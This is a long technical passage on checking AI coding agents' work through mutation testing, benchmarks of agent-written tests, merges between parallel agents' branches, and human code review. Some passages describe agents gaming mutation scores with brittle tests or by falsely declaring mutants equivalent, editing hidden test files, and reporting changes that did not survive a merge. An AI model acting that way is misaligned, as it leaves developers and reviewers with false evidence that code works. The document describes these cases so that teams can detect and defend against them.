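The running time of mutation testing is roughly the number of mutants multiplied by the time needed to test each one. If a program has 2,000 mutants and its tests take three minutes, testing them all takes 100 hours on one machine. If the tool runs only the tests that reach the changed line, and these take five seconds on average, the total falls to under three hours. The work is also easy to split between machines.

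Reducing the time people spend reading survivors is harder. Google has about two billion lines of code, so mutating all of it would produce far more survivors than anyone could read. *Practical Mutation Testing at Scale* (Petrović et al.) describes Google's system, which instead runs when a developer submits a change for review. It mutates only lines that the developer added or modified and that at least one test runs, with at most one mutant per line. It then shows the developer and reviewers a limited number of survivors as comments on the code. Of nearly 17 million mutants from 776,740 changes, 12.5% survived.

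Developers initially considered 15% of the reported mutants worth writing a test for. Google then added more than a hundred rules to suppress mutants in code such as logging, time limits and configuration flags, and that share rose to 89%.

An agent could damage some of the suppressed code without anyone noticing. If it lengthens a time limit or removes a cache, ordinary tests will probably still pass, and Google's rules would keep mutation testing from revealing that gap. The rules make sense for developers who must deal with every comment during a review. Before a long agent run, a team could switch the rules off for code where logs or time limits matter, such as payment processing.

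Making only one mutant per line can also miss gaps in the tests. In their study of bugs, Petrović and colleagues found that mutants of the same line usually either all survive or all die. But the expiry check is an exception once the team has added the test for 1 July, because that test kills the deletion but not the change to `>=`. A team that can run more mutants should use them on conditions like this one.

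Surviving mutants led Google's developers to improve their tests. Petrović and colleagues found that the median code change gained one edited block of test code during review when developers saw mutants, and none when they saw only coverage. Fewer new mutants survived in files that had been through mutation testing more often. However, projects chose whether to take part, so the teams that did may already have cared more about testing.

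### Aiming mutants at one kind of harm

Meta reduced the number of mutants in another way, by generating only faults related to a particular concern. *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta* (Foster, Harper and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called ACH and its use on privacy. A language model receives a past privacy bug, a piece of the program and its tests, and writes a version of the program containing a similar bug. ACH keeps this mutant only if it builds and passes all existing tests. The model then judges whether the mutant behaves differently from the original. If so, it writes new tests, and ACH checks that they pass on the original and fail on the mutant.

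In the last two months of 2024, ACH processed 10,795 classes (units of related code) in Meta's Android software. It produced 9,095 mutants that the existing tests missed, classified 4,660 of them as real changes in behaviour, and generated 571 tests. In trials on WhatsApp and Messenger, engineers accepted 73% of the 191 tests they reviewed, although they considered only 36% relevant to privacy. Acceptance shows that engineers found the tests useful, which is weaker evidence than a count of real bugs caught.

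Of the 571 tests, 277 ran no additional lines of code. A team that accepted only new tests that raised coverage would have discarded these, even though each one catches a fault that every earlier test missed.

Letting a model write the mutants made equivalent mutants a bigger problem. A quarter of the 9,095 mutants were identical to the original code, and others differed only in a comment describing a bug that the model had not introduced. In a hand-checked sample of 381, the model found only 47% of the equivalent mutants. Adding two simple steps, removing added comments and discarding identical copies, raised this to 96%, and 95% of the mutants that this combination rejected were equivalent.

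### How strong agents' own tests are

Agents now write many of the tests that check their later work. *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* recommends mutation testing, especially when one agent writes both the code and its tests, because the agent can carry the same misunderstanding into both. Recent measurements of agents' tests seem to conflict, largely because the agents had different tasks and the researchers used different standards.

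*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) set the hardest task, asking agents to write complete test suites for 165 command-line programs from detailed specifications, without seeing the code. Each suite was run on a working version of the program and on an average of 74 mutants, each of which broke one requirement. Only tests that passed on the working version counted towards the mutation score. In a separate task, the same models wrote the programs.

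| Model | Valid tests | Mutation score | Reference tests passed by the model's own programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The better models' tests nearly always expected the right behaviour, but they checked too little of it. For example, one specification said that a code-search command must accept several files, and a mutant ignored the second file. Claude Opus 5 caught the fault by testing with two files, while GPT-5.6 Sol tested with only one. When Egashira and colleagues also gave Sol the working program, the share of its tests that were valid rose to 98.4%, but its mutation score rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%, so uncertainty about the correct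 answers was not the main problem. More reasoning raised Sol's score from 31.3% at low effort to 46.5% at the highest setting tested. The combined test suites of Opus, Sol and Gemini still missed 41% of the mutants.

These mutants are unusually hard to kill. Egashira and colleagues refined them until 73% failed only one of the reference tests, whereas changing a minus to a plus in an ordinary program may break dozens of tests. The scores also aren't a comparison of agents with people. The reference suites kill every mutant by design, and a coding agent also built those suites, guided by the working program and the developers' tests.

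In *SWE Atlas*, Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues (2026) gave agents the code of an existing project and asked them to test a particular behaviour. The researchers ran the tests on the working code, then again after replacing the relevant code with a stub that did nothing. One task concerned a function that processes incoming mail in paperless-ngx, a document manager. GPT-5.4 tested it with messages already marked as read, for which the function correctly did nothing and returned 0. The tests checked for that, so they still passed when the researchers replaced the entire function with `return 0`.

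A better test would start with unread messages and check that the function marks them as read. The 2016 tool, which tries a second return value, would not have exposed this weakness, because the test would fail on `return 1` and the tool would count the function as tested. The best agent on SWE Atlas's 90 test-writing tasks, GPT-5.4 in Codex, succeeded in 44% of them. Success also required the tests to cover an expert-written list of cases, so not all of the other 56% missed an emptied function.

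Leith's August 2026 study is more favourable. It directly compares tests that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote while building a real tool over several weeks, mostly without being asked for tests, with those from Django and pandas, two large Python projects with mainly human-written tests. Leith scored individual tests, first by undoing the code change that each test had accompanied and then by planting faults in the changed code.

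| Measure | Claude's tool | Django | pandas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that failed when Leith undid the change | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
| Mutants of the changed code that the tests killed | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |

The first measure is easy to pass when a change adds a new function, because undoing the change removes the function and the test cannot run. The second measure avoids this problem and gives Claude a slight advantage. Leith concludes that recent Claude models' tests are no weaker than the human ones, but the two sets of tests covered different programs, and Django's code may be harder to test than a tool of about 21,000 lines. The result also applies only to Python and Claude. In another project, Quay, 10.3% of tests by older Claude models had critical flaws, compared with 3.7% for newer models.

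*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) also found that agents' tests compare well with people's. The average mutation score was 75.2% for Claude, 64.7% for Cursor, 54.6% for Codex and 56.6% for human authors. About 14% of Claude's tests and about 14% of the human tests were vacuous, meaning they passed even when a stub replaced the code. Counting assertions would have been a poor substitute for these measurements, because Codex's tests had the highest density of assertions and the lowest mutation score. *Testing with AI Agents* (2026) found that agents' tests have a higher density of assertions than people's, but did not determine whether they catch more faults.

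Agents' tests can therefore miss about half of the planted faults and still be as good as people's, because many human tests miss them too. A team has no particular reason to distrust a test because an agent wrote it, but even a large test suite can still pass after a deletion.

### Letting a model write tests for the survivors

Writing a test for each survivor is tedious, but a model can do much of it. Otterson (2026), in *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code*, measured the benefit in an experiment with a plan published in advance. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote a test suite for a Python module, and mutmut listed the surviving mutants. A critic, which was the same model with different instructions, then wrote tests to kill them. The critic worked for up to four rounds, stopping early if two rounds in a row killed no new mutants.

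Otterson ran this five times on each of four modules. The critic killed an average of 78% of the mutants that the first suite had missed (95% interval: 59% to 94%). Module averages ranged from 50% to 99%. In one module with 69 mutants, the number killed rose from about 35 to about 60. Each additional kill cost 2.4 cents, or 0.4 cents with GPT-5.6 Terra as the critic. Otterson did not remove equivalent mutants, so some of the surviving mutants may be impossible to kill.

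Several safeguards from the experiment are worth copying. The critic could add tests but not change existing ones. Every new test had to pass twice on the undamaged code, which removed tests with wrong expectations and some unstable ones. A configuration error had silently left new tests out of some earlier runs, so Otterson also planted a fault that a new test had to catch, to prove that the new tests were running.

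Otterson scored the critic on the same mutants it had seen, so the 78% does not measure how well the new tests would catch other faults. An agent can raise such a score without improving the tests much. In the extreme case, a test that compares the source file with a saved copy kills every mutant, including the equivalent ones, but it also fails on every legitimate change. A less obvious way is to write tests that check internal function calls or the exact wording of messages. An agent could also raise the score by declaring surviving mutants equivalent when they are hard to kill.

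A team can guard against this in three ways:

- Score the finished tests on new mutants that the agent has not seen, preferably from different operators.
- Run the tests on a harmless rewrite of the baseline, for example one with different names for local variables, and reject any test that fails.
- Have a person, or a model that did not write the tests, decide which survivors are equivalent.

### When to run it

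Mutation testing is most useful before a long run, while the baseline is intact and the team can still add tests to the protected set. Emptying each function in turn takes little enough compute to do for the whole program, and it shows which functions have no effective tests. The team can then use finer mutants on the code most at risk, which includes the files the task will touch, the functions many others depend on, and anything that handles money, permissions or deleting data.

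Teams usually find more surviving mutants than they have time to fix. They should keep a list of where the rest are, because passing tests are weak evidence that the code in those places is correct. If the agent later changes one of those lines, a person should read that part of the diff even if every test passes.

Mutation testing is also worth repeating on each change, since new code brings new gaps in the tests and the next task will build on that code. Edits outside the scope of the task need the most attention. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) planted 1,962 mutants in code agents had patched while working on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's hidden tests killed 83.4% of the mutants in code the task required the agents to change, but only 31.2% in code they had changed unnecessarily.

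Google's method of mutating added and modified lines cannot help with a line that the agent has deleted. For each statement on the list of removals, the team can instead make a copy of the baseline that lacks only that statement and run the protected tests on it:

- If no test fails, the tests could not have noticed the loss, and a person has to judge the removal. With the original tests, the discount edit falls into this group.
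- If a test fails on the copy but passes on the agent's version, the agent has probably preserved the behaviour in another form, for example by moving the expiry check into a function that `apply_discount` calls.

Meta treats the whole change as if it were a mutant. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a model writes tests for a risky change that pass on the old version and fail on the new one. For the discount edit, a test with an expired code would do this, and somebody could then ask the developer whether the shop was meant to start accepting expired codes. A second method asks the model what could go wrong with the change, builds mutants of the old version from the answers, and writes tests to kill them. The first method found a difference in behaviour in 4.0% of changes and the second in 7.9%.

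Most such differences are intentional. Becker and colleagues filtered the results and asked engineers about 41 of them. The engineers confirmed eight as bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures. They needed only a few minutes to dismiss an intended change, so five questions per confirmed bug may be reasonable. The study does not give a miss rate because nobody knows how many other bugs were in the changes the system examined.

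## Checking merges between parallel branches

Two agents' branches can each pass every check described so far and still break the program when somebody merges them, because neither agent has run the combined code. Agents often work in parallel. *AI Agent Pull Requests on GitHub* (Xu, Subramanian and Karthik, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025, and found that 79% were open at the same time as another agent's pull request in the same repository.

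### How Git combines two branches

Git performs a three-way merge. It compares the latest version of each branch, usually called left and right, with their base, the most recent version that both branches share. The base is just a point in the history, and may differ from the baseline that the team recorded. For each part of a file, Git follows these rules:

| Left, compared with the base | Right, compared with the base | Merged version |
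|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | Keeps the base text |
| Changed | Unchanged | Takes left's change |
| Changed | Changed in the same way | Takes that change |
| Changed | Changed differently | Textual conflict |

Git treats a deletion as a change. If one branch deletes a function that the other has not changed, Git leaves the function out of the merged version without reporting a conflict. A silent destructive edit on one branch therefore normally reaches the merged version with no warning.

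Xu and colleagues divide conflicts into three layers:

- In a textual conflict, both branches change the same lines differently, or one changes a file that the other deletes.
- In a build conflict, Git merges the branches, but the result does not compile or fails automatic code analysis. For example, left adds a required input to a function, and right adds a call that does not supply it.
- In a semantic conflict, the merged program compiles and runs but does the wrong thing.

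Python programs have no compiler to catch most build conflicts, so these tend to appear only when the affected line runs. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (Xia, Wu and Park, 2026) gives an example based on Django. One branch renames `phone2numeric`, a function that turns the letters in a phone number into digits, while the other adds a new function that calls it by its old name. Git merges the two, the file loads normally, and the program fails only when something calls the new function.

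### How work disappears in a clean merge

Two harmless deletions can add up to a harmful one. Da Silva, Borba and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Semantic Conflicts with Unit Tests*, describe a case modelled on a real merge in jsoup. A function that cleans up text removed extra spaces twice, and two developers each decided to delete the redundant call:

```java
void cleanText() {
    removeDuplicatedWords();
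    removeComments();
    normalizeWhitespace();     // left deletes this line
}

void removeDuplicatedWords() {
    // ...
    normalizeWhitespace();     // right deletes this line
}
```

The two branches each delete a different call that removes extra spaces. Each branch still removes the spaces because it keeps the call the other deleted, but the merged version has neither call, so the spaces remain. Git reports no conflict because the deletions are in different places.

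New code can also go missing in a merge. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents 652 tasks in 12 software libraries. Each agent added a feature in its own copy of the code, and the two could exchange messages. The researchers then merged the copies and ran both features' tests. In one run, the first agent reported adding two functions, `register_filter` and `unregister_filter`, to a file. The second agent rewrote a class in the same file and told its partner that the changes should combine cleanly. The merge reported no conflicts, but the two functions were missing, and the tests failed when importing one of them.

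Khatua and colleagues attribute the loss to the second agent's rewrite, but do not show how it got through Git's merge. Under the rules above, Git should have either kept the new functions or reported a conflict. Perhaps the first agent's final code lacked the functions despite its report. The benchmark's merging procedure may also have removed them. When an ordinary merge does not produce working code, the procedure tries keeping both sides' lines, and if that fails, it uses a small model.

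Similar doubts apply to another run, in which one agent said it had added a step to rotate photos upright, and the other added a step to crop them afterwards. The branches merged without conflict, but the merged function only cropped the photos. In both runs, a clean merge was no evidence that both agents' work had survived.

An ordinary Git merge can also lose code. Suppose an agent merges the latest main version into its branch, then overwrites a file with an older copy still in its context. This deletes whatever other people have added to the file since that copy was made. When the branch is merged back into main, Git uses the main version the agent merged earlier as the base, so it treats the missing lines as a deliberate deletion.

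### How often agents' branches conflict

*AGENTICFLICT* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) simulated merging 107,026 pull requests by AI agents into their target branches and found textual conflicts in 29,609 of them (27.67%). The conflict rate was about 10% for pull requests that changed around 2 lines and nearly 30% for those that changed around 25, and it levelled off at about a third for larger ones. So an agent that rewrites a file to add one line probably also makes a conflict more likely.

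The sample included only pull requests that were still open or had been closed without merging. Git does not preserve the conflicts that developers resolve before a merge, so Ogenrwot and Businge could not reconstruct them for merged requests. Some requests may have stayed unmerged because of a conflict, as happened with one that a contributor to Codex abandoned. The 27.67% is therefore not the conflict rate for agents' pull requests in general.

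Xu and colleagues instead merged pairs of agents' pull requests that were open at the same time. They took one pair from each of 747 repositories, because ten very active repositories accounted for 91% of all pairs, and could test 716. Textual conflicts occurred in 119 of 601 pairs from the same product, such as two Codex runs (19.8%), and in 48 of 115 pairs from different products (41.7%). Mixing products may not be what doubled the rate, because only 122 of the 2,807 repositories had overlapping requests from different products, and those repositories may differ in other ways.

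In 26.8% of Git's conflict reports, one side had modified a file that the other had deleted. A pair with many conflicting files contributes many reports, so this figure is not the share of pairs with such a conflict. These conflicts need particular care because accepting the deletion also discards the other agent's changes to the file.

### Why visible conflicts do not measure silent ones

A textual conflict stops the merge until someone resolves it. Silent damage occurs in merges that Git reports as clean. About 80% of the same-agent pairs in Xu and colleagues' sample merged cleanly, but their figures don't measure how many of those merges were broken.

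Many textual conflicts are also harmless. In CooperBench, when the agents could not exchange messages, ordinary merges produced working code in an average of 8.6% of tasks across five models. Keeping both sides' lines wherever Git reported a conflict raised this to 16.9%. So about half of those successes involved a conflict that could be resolved without choosing between the two sides.

Reducing textual conflicts does not necessarily make the combined code work. Most of the models in CooperBench produced fewer conflicts when the agents could exchange messages, but their code was no more likely to pass both sets of tests after all the merging steps. In one case, two agents exchanged ten messages, more than 3,000 words, about which lines of a grouping function each would edit. They never agreed on the default for a new setting that made grouping case-sensitive. One intended it to be off, while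 the other reported it as on, and the task failed.

The kind of task affects whether a failure shows up as a merge conflict. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, built 155 pairs of tasks that fail unless the two agents' work fits together, and examined Claude Opus 4.8's failures on 85 of them. Some pairs required incompatible edits to the same code. When each agent's code for these pairs worked alone but the combination failed, the merge produced a textual conflict 98% of the time. In other pairs, one agent's code had to work with the other's. In 53% of the failures on these, Git merged the branches cleanly, but the two agents' code did not match in a name, a function's inputs or the form of the data.

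### Measuring interference

Xia and colleagues built a benchmark called STALE, which looks for silent conflicts by running the merged code. They define interference as the number of tests that pass on each branch alone but fail on the merged version:

```text
interference = number of tests in F(merge) that are in neither F(left) nor F(right)
```

Here F is the set of tests that fail on a version. The researchers paired merged pull requests from Django's history that changed at least one file in common. They kept 417 pairs that merged without a textual conflict and worked from a shared starting version. Agents then did the two tasks in each pair separately. Only one of the 834 runs showed interference, and one test failed in that run.

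Xia and colleagues' first counts of interference were much higher because of two grading errors. Agents had sometimes edited the test files, so the hidden tests did not always apply consistently. The researchers had also run each branch against only its own task's tests, but the merged version against both tasks' tests. If the right branch alone broke one of the left branch's tests, the failure first appeared after the merge and looked like interference. Almost all the apparent interference vanished when the researchers discarded the agents' test edits and ran both tasks' tests on every version.

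The corrected rule may exclude too many tests. A test of left's new feature fails on right alone because right lacks the feature, so the formula excludes that test even if the merge breaks the feature. Most of the hidden tests for the Django pairs probably check new behaviour, since Xia and colleagues required them to fail before the developers' change and pass after it. If they applied the formula as written, they could have missed real interference. However, the developers' changes to the examined pairs merged without failing any hidden tests, so a low figure is plausible for this sample.

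In a separate experiment, Xia and colleagues took 12 real Django functions and wrote scripts that renamed each one, gave it a new required input or changed the form of its result. On a parallel branch, GPT-5.5 wrote new code that called the old version. In 105 of 108 runs (97%), the new code worked alone and merged cleanly but failed on the merged version. Xia and colleagues must have counted these failures in another way, because the formula would have excluded the tests of the new code, which the scripted branch lacks.

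In another 108 runs, the agent received a short message describing the other change, and 89 of these runs succeeded. Some of the remaining 19 failed visibly because the agent edited the changed function itself and caused a textual conflict.

Neither figure is an estimate of how often parallel agents interfere in practice. In the Django history, developers and reviewers had already made the pull requests compatible. Xia and colleagues also count a run only if each agent's code passes its own task's tests, and they do not report how many of the 834 met that condition. The constructed tasks have the opposite bias, because a script made a breaking change to the function the agent had to call. The study found interference in the majority of the constructed tasks only, although Mediratta and colleagues cite it without that restriction. A realistic estimate would require records of parallel agents'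 work from before anyone reviewed or repaired it.

### Testing the merged version

A team can use the same comparison on its own merges if it also tests the base:

1. Find the base with `git merge-base`, and create the merged version.
2. Combine the protected tests with the new tests from both branches.
3. Run the whole set on the base, left, right and the merged version.
4. Compare the results test by test, using the table below.
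5. Check that each branch's additions are present in the merged version.
6. Accept exactly the version that passed. If the main version changes first, start again.

| Base | Left | Right | Merged | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | The combination broke old behaviour |
| Fail or cannot run | Pass | Fail or cannot run | Fail | The merge lost or broke left's new behaviour |
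| Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Right broke or deliberately changed this behaviour on its own |

The same rules apply with left and right swapped. Without the base results, the last two rows would look alike whenever the test fails on the right branch.

Step 6 matters because a CI result can go out of date. If two branches both pass and somebody then merges one, the other has not been tested with the newly merged changes.

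With more than two branches, the team should merge one at a time and run the tests after each merge. Testing every pair of ten branches would take 45 merges and still miss a failure that occurs only when three changes are combined. The risk seems to grow with the number of agents. In a small CooperBench experiment with 46 tasks, the success rate fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four.

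### The cached-price example

Xia and colleagues illustrate a semantic conflict with a service that reads and writes prices directly in a database. Left adds a cache, which keeps prices in memory so that later reads are faster. Right adds a function that changes many prices at once:

```python
# Left
cache = {}

def get_price(item):
    if item not in cache:
        cache[item] = db[item]
    return cache[item]

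def update_price(item, price):
    db[item] = price
    cache.pop(item, None)      # discard the old price

# Right
def bulk_update(prices):
    db.update(prices)
```

Left's code works as long as every price change also clears the cached price. Right's function does not do this, because there was no cache when the agent wrote it. Suppose an item costs 100 and each test starts with an empty cache:

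| Test | Base | Left | Right | Merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Update the price to 80, then read it | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Bulk-update the price to 80, then read it | Cannot run | Cannot run | Pass | Pass |
| Read the price, bulk-update it to 80, then read it again | Cannot run | Cannot run | Pass | Fail |

In the last test, the first read stores 100 in the cache, so the second read returns 100 instead of 80. Comparing with the base catches this failure, but counting only tests that pass on both branches would miss it, because the left branch has no `bulk_update` function and the test cannot run there.

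That test helps only if someone has written it. Right's author would more naturally write the second test, which passes on the merged version because nothing has filled the cache yet. Someone who doesn't know about the cache would see no reason to read the price beforehand. So after a clean merge, it is worth asking a person or a model to read both diffs and write tests that use the two changes together.

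### Checking that additions survive

To find lost additions, a program can reuse the `statements` function from the inventory comparison, which lists the statements in each function:

```python
base, left, right, merged = [
    statements(f) for f in (base_file, left_file, right_file, merged_file)]

for side, code in (("left", left), ("right", right)):
    for name, body in code.items():
        for s in body:
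            if s not in base.get(name, []) and s not in merged.get(name, []):
                print(side, "lost from", name + ":", s)
```

If the first agent's code did contain `register_filter` and `unregister_filter`, this check would list their statements as lost. It also gives false alarms, for example when someone resolves a conflict by combining two edited statements into a new one.

The check would miss the text-cleaning example, because both developers only deleted code. A second check catches that case by reporting any function that has callers in the base and in both branches but none in the merged version. Neither check would catch the cached-price failure, because the merge keeps every line from both branches and the program still uses all the functions.

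### Generating tests for a merge

Da Silva and colleagues built a tool called SAM that generates tests for merges of Java code. When Git reports no conflict, SAM builds the base, left, right and merged versions. Test generators create inputs for left and right, and record the results as expected answers. SAM runs each test three times on all four versions, discards unstable ones, and looks for the patterns in the first two rows of the table of explanations above. The table also covers tests that end in an error instead of a wrong answer, but SAM ignores those.

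The researchers tested SAM on 85 pairs of changes from 31 open-source projects, after checking by hand which pairs interfered. SAM found 9 of the 28 that did, and wrongly reported interference in 3 of the other 57. In one detected case, from the database library HikariCP, the left branch added a condition that a retry counter had to be zero, and the right branch changed the counter's starting value. A generated test expected 10 connections but got −30 on the merged version.

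SAM examines a merge only if both branches changed the same method, constructor or field. As described, it would skip the cached-price example, and also the text-cleaning example that Da Silva and colleagues use to introduce SAM. Its 68% miss rate covers only merges that meet this condition, so it probably understates the miss rate across all merges.

Static analysis looks for interference without running the program. It marks which branch changed each line of the merged code, then traces whether a value from one branch's change reaches the other's. This often causes false alarms when one branch has only reorganised code. Suppose one branch moves a tax calculation into its own function, and the other changes the discount rule that feeds into it. The analysis reports interference because the discounted value flows into the moved code, even though moving the code does not affect the result.

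*RefFilter* (Lira, Borba and colleagues, 2025) reduced these false alarms by adding tools that recognise refactoring. It drops a warning if all the changes from one branch that are involved in the warning appear to be refactoring. The table compares RefFilter's results on 99 merges, 28 of which had real interference, with SAM's results on its own sample.

| Method | Interference missed | False alarms |
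|---|---|---|
| SAM | 19 of 28 (68%) | 3 of 57 (5%) |
| Static analysis | 13 of 28 (46%) | 32 of 71 (45%) |
| Static analysis with RefFilter | 14 of 28 (50%) | 22 of 71 (31%) |

On a larger set of 1,087 merges, static analysis alone reported possible interference in 425. RefFilter dropped 91 of those warnings, and the researchers judged 68 of those removals correct. Most of its mistakes involved a change in a variable's type, which the tools treated as harmless even when the new type behaved differently.

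SAM rarely raises false alarms, so its warnings deserve immediate attention. Static analysis catches more interference, but most of its warnings on the 99 merges were false, even with RefFilter. Static analysis is therefore more useful for choosing which parts of a merge to read or test than for blocking merges. These samples all come from ordinary Java projects, so the miss rates may differ for agents' code or for Python.

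### When a model resolves a conflict

A badly resolved merge conflict can silently discard changes, and agents increasingly resolve these conflicts. *Merge-Bench* (Schesch and Ernst, 2026) compared models' resolutions of 7,938 individual conflicts from 1,439 GitHub repositories with those the developers had committed. The best models matched the developers' resolutions, apart from comments and spacing, in fewer than 60% of cases.

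The other 40% or more were not all mistakes, because different code can do the same thing and models had instructions to leave a conflict unresolved if they were unsure. The task was also artificially difficult because models saw at most 20 lines on either side of the conflict and could not run tests. The commercial models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. The study shows that matching the developers' decision from a short extract is hard, but it does not give an error rate for a current agent with access to the whole repository.

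*Rover* (2026) reports that when a model has too little context and both sides' edits look reasonable, it often keeps one side's code and discards the other's. This loss can be silent because the discarded side's tests may be the only sign that anything is missing, and the same resolution may drop those too.

Git's default display makes it easy to overlook a merge that discarded one branch's changes. For a merge, `git show` omits any part where the result matches one of the two branches, so it shows nothing for a conflict that somebody resolved by keeping one side unchanged. The command `git show --remerge-diff` repeats the merge automatically and shows how the committed version differs from the automatic result, including every conflict and the lines that the resolver discarded.

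Whoever resolves a merge conflict needs to know what both branches were for. A single Claude Opus 4.8 agent given both of Mediratta and colleagues' conflicting tasks satisfied both in 62% of cases. When two agents worked separately, their combined code did so in only 16%, even after a small model tried to repair the merge. For six combinations of other models and agent programs, the repair model raised the separate agents' average success rate from 9% to 19%, while a single agent with both tasks averaged 60%. The repair model, which came from CooperBench, saw only a few lines around each conflict, so a stronger model with both task descriptions would probably do better.

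### Messages and taking turns

Telling agents about each other's work can prevent some conflicts, but it will probably work less often than in Xia and colleagues' experiment, where 89 of 108 runs succeeded. The agent in that experiment received an accurate and complete description of a finished change before writing any code. In Mediratta and colleagues' experiments, agents had to write messages while they worked. About a third of the messages went unread, and the recipient read only 21% to 23% before making its first edit. Messaging raised Claude Opus 4.8's success rate on conflicting tasks from 16% to between 20% and 32%, depending on the method.

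Starting the second agent from the first agent's finished code worked better, with a success rate of 54%. This avoids a merge, but the second agent can overwrite the first one's work. Mediratta and colleagues found that this happened in 23% of handovers on conflicting tasks and 5% on tasks that had to work together. The first agent's requirement still passed its tests in 37% of runs with an overwrite, compared with 73% of runs without one.

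Showing the second agent the history of the first one's edits raised the rate of overwriting from 15% to 30% of handovers. Judging from the transcripts, agents that saw the history often treated edits under another agent's name as failed attempts at their own task, whereas agents without it sometimes treated the same code as existing behaviour and built on it. Git cannot report a conflict in a handover, because the second agent's deletion is another commit on the same branch. The team therefore needs to add the first agent's tests to the protected set and record a new baseline before the second agent starts.

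## What human code reviewers catch and miss

A human reviewer can notice damage that no test covers, such as the missing expiry check, so many teams rely on review as the last safeguard before a merge. In a recent experiment, however, people working with a coding agent failed to fix 61% of the faults that had passed the automatic checks. In real projects, many changes made by agents get no human review, and some approvals under a person's name come from an agent.

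### How researchers measure misses

Researchers can measure a reviewer's miss rate by planting defects in code and counting how many the reviewer overlooks. The count is reliable because they know every planted defect. But the rate depends heavily on which defects they choose, and reviewers may read more carefully in an experiment than at work, or less carefully because nothing is at stake.

The alternative is to trace bugs found later back to the reviews that missed them. This method uses real bugs from real projects, but it leaves out those that nobody has found yet. Researchers also can't calculate a miss rate unless they count the defects that reviewers caught.

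Tracing works poorly for deletions. The usual method takes the lines that a fix changed and asks Git which commit last modified them. When the fix restores a deleted line, it only adds code, so there is no old line to look up. Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021), in *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, dealt with added code by looking up the lines just before and after it, and then checked the results by hand. If those neighbouring lines are older than the deletion, Git names a commit that had nothing to do with the loss. Someone investigating a single deletion can search the history for the missing text instead:

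```bash
git log -S'today > code.expires'
```

This lists the commits that changed how often the text occurs, including the one that removed it.

### From formal inspection to light review

In a formal inspection, reviewers went through the code with checklists and discussed it face to face. Inspections at IBM reportedly found 82% of defects, an often-quoted figure. Such percentages are based only on known defects, so they fall each time a user finds another.

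Most teams now use a lighter process, in which reviewers comment on a diff in an online tool. *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (Krutauz, Dey and colleagues, 2020) reports that recent studies suggest the focus has also shifted from finding defects early to discussing problems and sharing knowledge. *Does Order Matter?* (2026) cites research in which 75% of the defects found in review concerned maintainability (how easy code is to understand and change). This figure describes the kind of defects reviewers found, not the share they found, so it doesn't contradict the IBM figure. It suggests that light review is better at spotting a confusing function than a missing rule.

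It is hard to show that light review reduces bugs. Krutauz and colleagues repeated an earlier study of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and applied its method to Google's Chrome browser to try to explain why some parts of each project had more bugs after release. Models that included review measures, such as the number of reviewers and the length of the discussion, fitted the data no better than models without them. Review may still prevent bugs, but the effect could be hidden if difficult code gets both more discussion and more bugs. So a team can't tell whether its reviews work by counting reviewers or comments.

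### An experiment with silent defects

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks each. In every task, a coding agent wrote one function, which the participant could read, edit, run with their own inputs or ask the agent about. The function had to pass automatic checks before the participant could submit it. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

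Each participant got six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct. In two others, a fault made the checks fail. The last two contained a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke a stated requirement. Participants readily identified the faults that made the checks fail, but they fixed the silent defect in only 28 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result (39%).

The rate varied widely between defects. In one task, 75% of participants fixed a function that ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from members' totals. Only 8% fixed a function that was supposed to merge overlapping class times but also merged classes where one began exactly as the other ended. The agent had written `<=` instead of `<`, an error much like the `>=` mutant of the discount function. The rate also rose with skill, from 17% for the six beginners to 57% for the seven advanced programmers. Experience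 with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues also recorded how far each participant got:

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible fault, but not the one present | 5 |
| Produced output that exposed the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
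| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Few participants skipped checking entirely, and most misses came from checks that could not have exposed the defect. For the refund function, a participant could rerun the example, ask the agent to check its own code or test a cancelled charge, and see nothing wrong. Testing a charge with an equal refund exposes the fault, because the total should be zero.

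In 40 of the 71 tasks, participants tested something that the requirements suggested might go wrong. They fixed the defect in 26 of those 40 tasks, but in only 2 of the other 31. Better programmers probably chose better tests, so telling everyone to test this way might raise the fix rate by less than this difference.

The participants' confidence did not reliably indicate whether they had caught the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, but finding and repairing a defect takes time, so the difference doesn't show that they would have caught more by reading more slowly.

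A visible failure may make people more careful, but only briefly. Participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a task with failing checks, but in 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. If the pattern is real, reviewers are least alert after a run of good changes, which is most of the time with a capable agent.

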